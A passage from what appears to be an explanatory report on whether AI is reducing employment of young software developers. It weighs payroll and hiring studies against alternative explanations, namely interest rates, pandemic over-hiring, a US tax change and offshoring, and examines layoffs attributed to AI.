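| How much people work from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, home working and degrees together | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education makes by far the largest difference. With all three adjustments, in the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 19-point disadvantage for the exposed jobs to a 3-point advantage, so the data no longer rule out zero. One possible explanation is that young graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that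 don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation but is not conclusive.

They also report that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022, employment in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones had returned roughly to its pre-pandemic level, and it then kept falling. The pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

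Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, but not in jobs where people mostly used it to help with their own work. This difference is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, and interest rates don't obviously explain it.

### Other studies of hiring and employment

Two Harvard researchers, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, reached a similar conclusion by comparing firms. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), they used résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for people to build the technology into its business. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by about 8% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came from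 slower hiring, with no rise in departures.

Firms that advertise for such people may differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring. For example, they may be more modern companies that hired too many juniors in 2021. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot largely avoids this problem and also found slower hiring with no detectable rise in departures.

Other researchers find little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale compared how quickly Americans moved between kinds of jobs after ChatGPT's release with how quickly they did so as computers and the internet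 spread, and found no clear disruption.

These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those workers is roughly 1% of the whole sample. Averages for the whole workforce could easily miss a change that small, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine* finds no widespread job losses. The Danish study also relied on workers who had jobs when surveyed, so it is less informative about people who weren't hired.

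### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

Among other changes affecting software companies at about the same time, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made it more expensive to fund start-ups and projects that would take years to pay off. Vacancies in occupations exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT was released, according to Indeed, so AI can't have started the decline. But higher rates explain less of what came later, because the gap among young workers kept widening long after rates had peaked, and adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to rates hardly changed it.

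Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Hylton, Ice and Krutsch (2022), in *What the long-term impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic could mean*, expected remote work, online shopping and remote medical appointments to keep demand for developers high through the decade. In the Bureau's figures, the number of developers grew by 12% from 2021 to 2022. A company that has hired three years' worth of engineers in one year may need few new ones for some time, even if its business is doing well. This earlier hiring is probably the best explanation for most of the fall in postings, because it fits the size of the boom and the timing of the decline. It explains the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs less well outside technology, where the hiring boom was smaller.

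A change in US tax law made developers more expensive. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they paid for it and had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen if the work was done abroad. A start-up that had $1 million in revenue and spent all of it on American developers made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

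The dates of the tax changes fit both the slump and the rebound in American postings, which makes tax a serious alternative to Claude Code as an explanation for the recovery. But American tax law can't easily explain why software's share of postings also rose in most other large economies. It also gave companies no particular reason to stop hiring juniors while keeping experienced staff.

Offshoring could explain that pattern better, if companies moved routine junior work abroad. But the tax change discouraged offshoring, and the gap among young workers barely shrinks after adjusting for whether a job can be done remotely, a rough proxy for whether it can be moved abroad. India's technology workforce grew by about 126,000 in the year to March 2025, less than half the increase of two years earlier. Some American work surely went to India, but these figures show no sign of a surge.

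A reasonable reading is that over-hiring and interest rates caused most of the early fall in developer vacancies, and that AI has since made it even harder for beginners to find work. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because the estimate for the most exposed jobs falls by about half after accounting for education.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Announcements of job cuts are weaker evidence than payroll data. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the 2026 cuts at Block and Snap to financial trouble, and other details also suggest that AI was not the cause. A data scientist who left Block despite being offered a 75% raise to stay wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Snap's chief executive said that AI wrote 65% of the company's new code, but the cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented reality division. If AI had made programmers unnecessary, Snap would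 more likely have cut programmers across the company.

Reporters can attribute layoffs to AI even when the company does not. In May, the accounting software maker Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts at the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and reporters connected the two. Intuit's chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management.

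Companies have a motive to mention AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI for this reason. A Forrester analyst said nine in ten companies preparing such layoffs had no working AI system ready to take over the jobs.

Companies have less reason to tell the government than investors that AI is replacing staff. In March 2025 New York added a box to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs, to be ticked if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2%. Employers may avoid the box because it invites bad publicity, so the true share is probably higher. But companies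 have boasted to investors about replacing staff with AI, and the near absence of ticked boxes suggests that some of those boasts were exaggerated.

The survey of executives is consistent with this. In it, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Another 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation. If AI then can't do the work, these companies will have to hire again or do less.

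### How long the effects might take

People who still expect mass replacement can reasonably reply that employment lags behind what AI can do. Karpathy thought coding agents basically did not work before December 2025. The Bureau's count for 2025 predates that month, the payroll data end about six months after it, and the Bureau will probably not publish its May 2026 survey until spring 2027. Most of the available evidence is therefore about chatbots and autocomplete.

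Companies also need time to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firing experienced staff is expensive and loses the knowledge that makes AI useful, so firms tend to hire fewer people instead. If a tenth of a company's engineers leave every year and it replaces none of them, its engineering staff takes about 22 years to fall by 90%. A quick fall of the size Amodei describes would require layoffs on a scale not seen in any of these data.

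But if employment takes years to respond to new technology, it is also harder to blame AI for the early decline in young workers' employment. They began to fall behind in exposed jobs in 2023, when few companies had reorganised around AI and the tools could do much less.

If stronger agents quickly affected hiring, the gap among young workers should have widened faster in 2026. It grew by about 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025, nearly half a point a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, just over a third of a point a month. The figures are rounded and the second period is short, so the difference between those rates is unreliable, but the gap was not obviously widening faster by June 2026.
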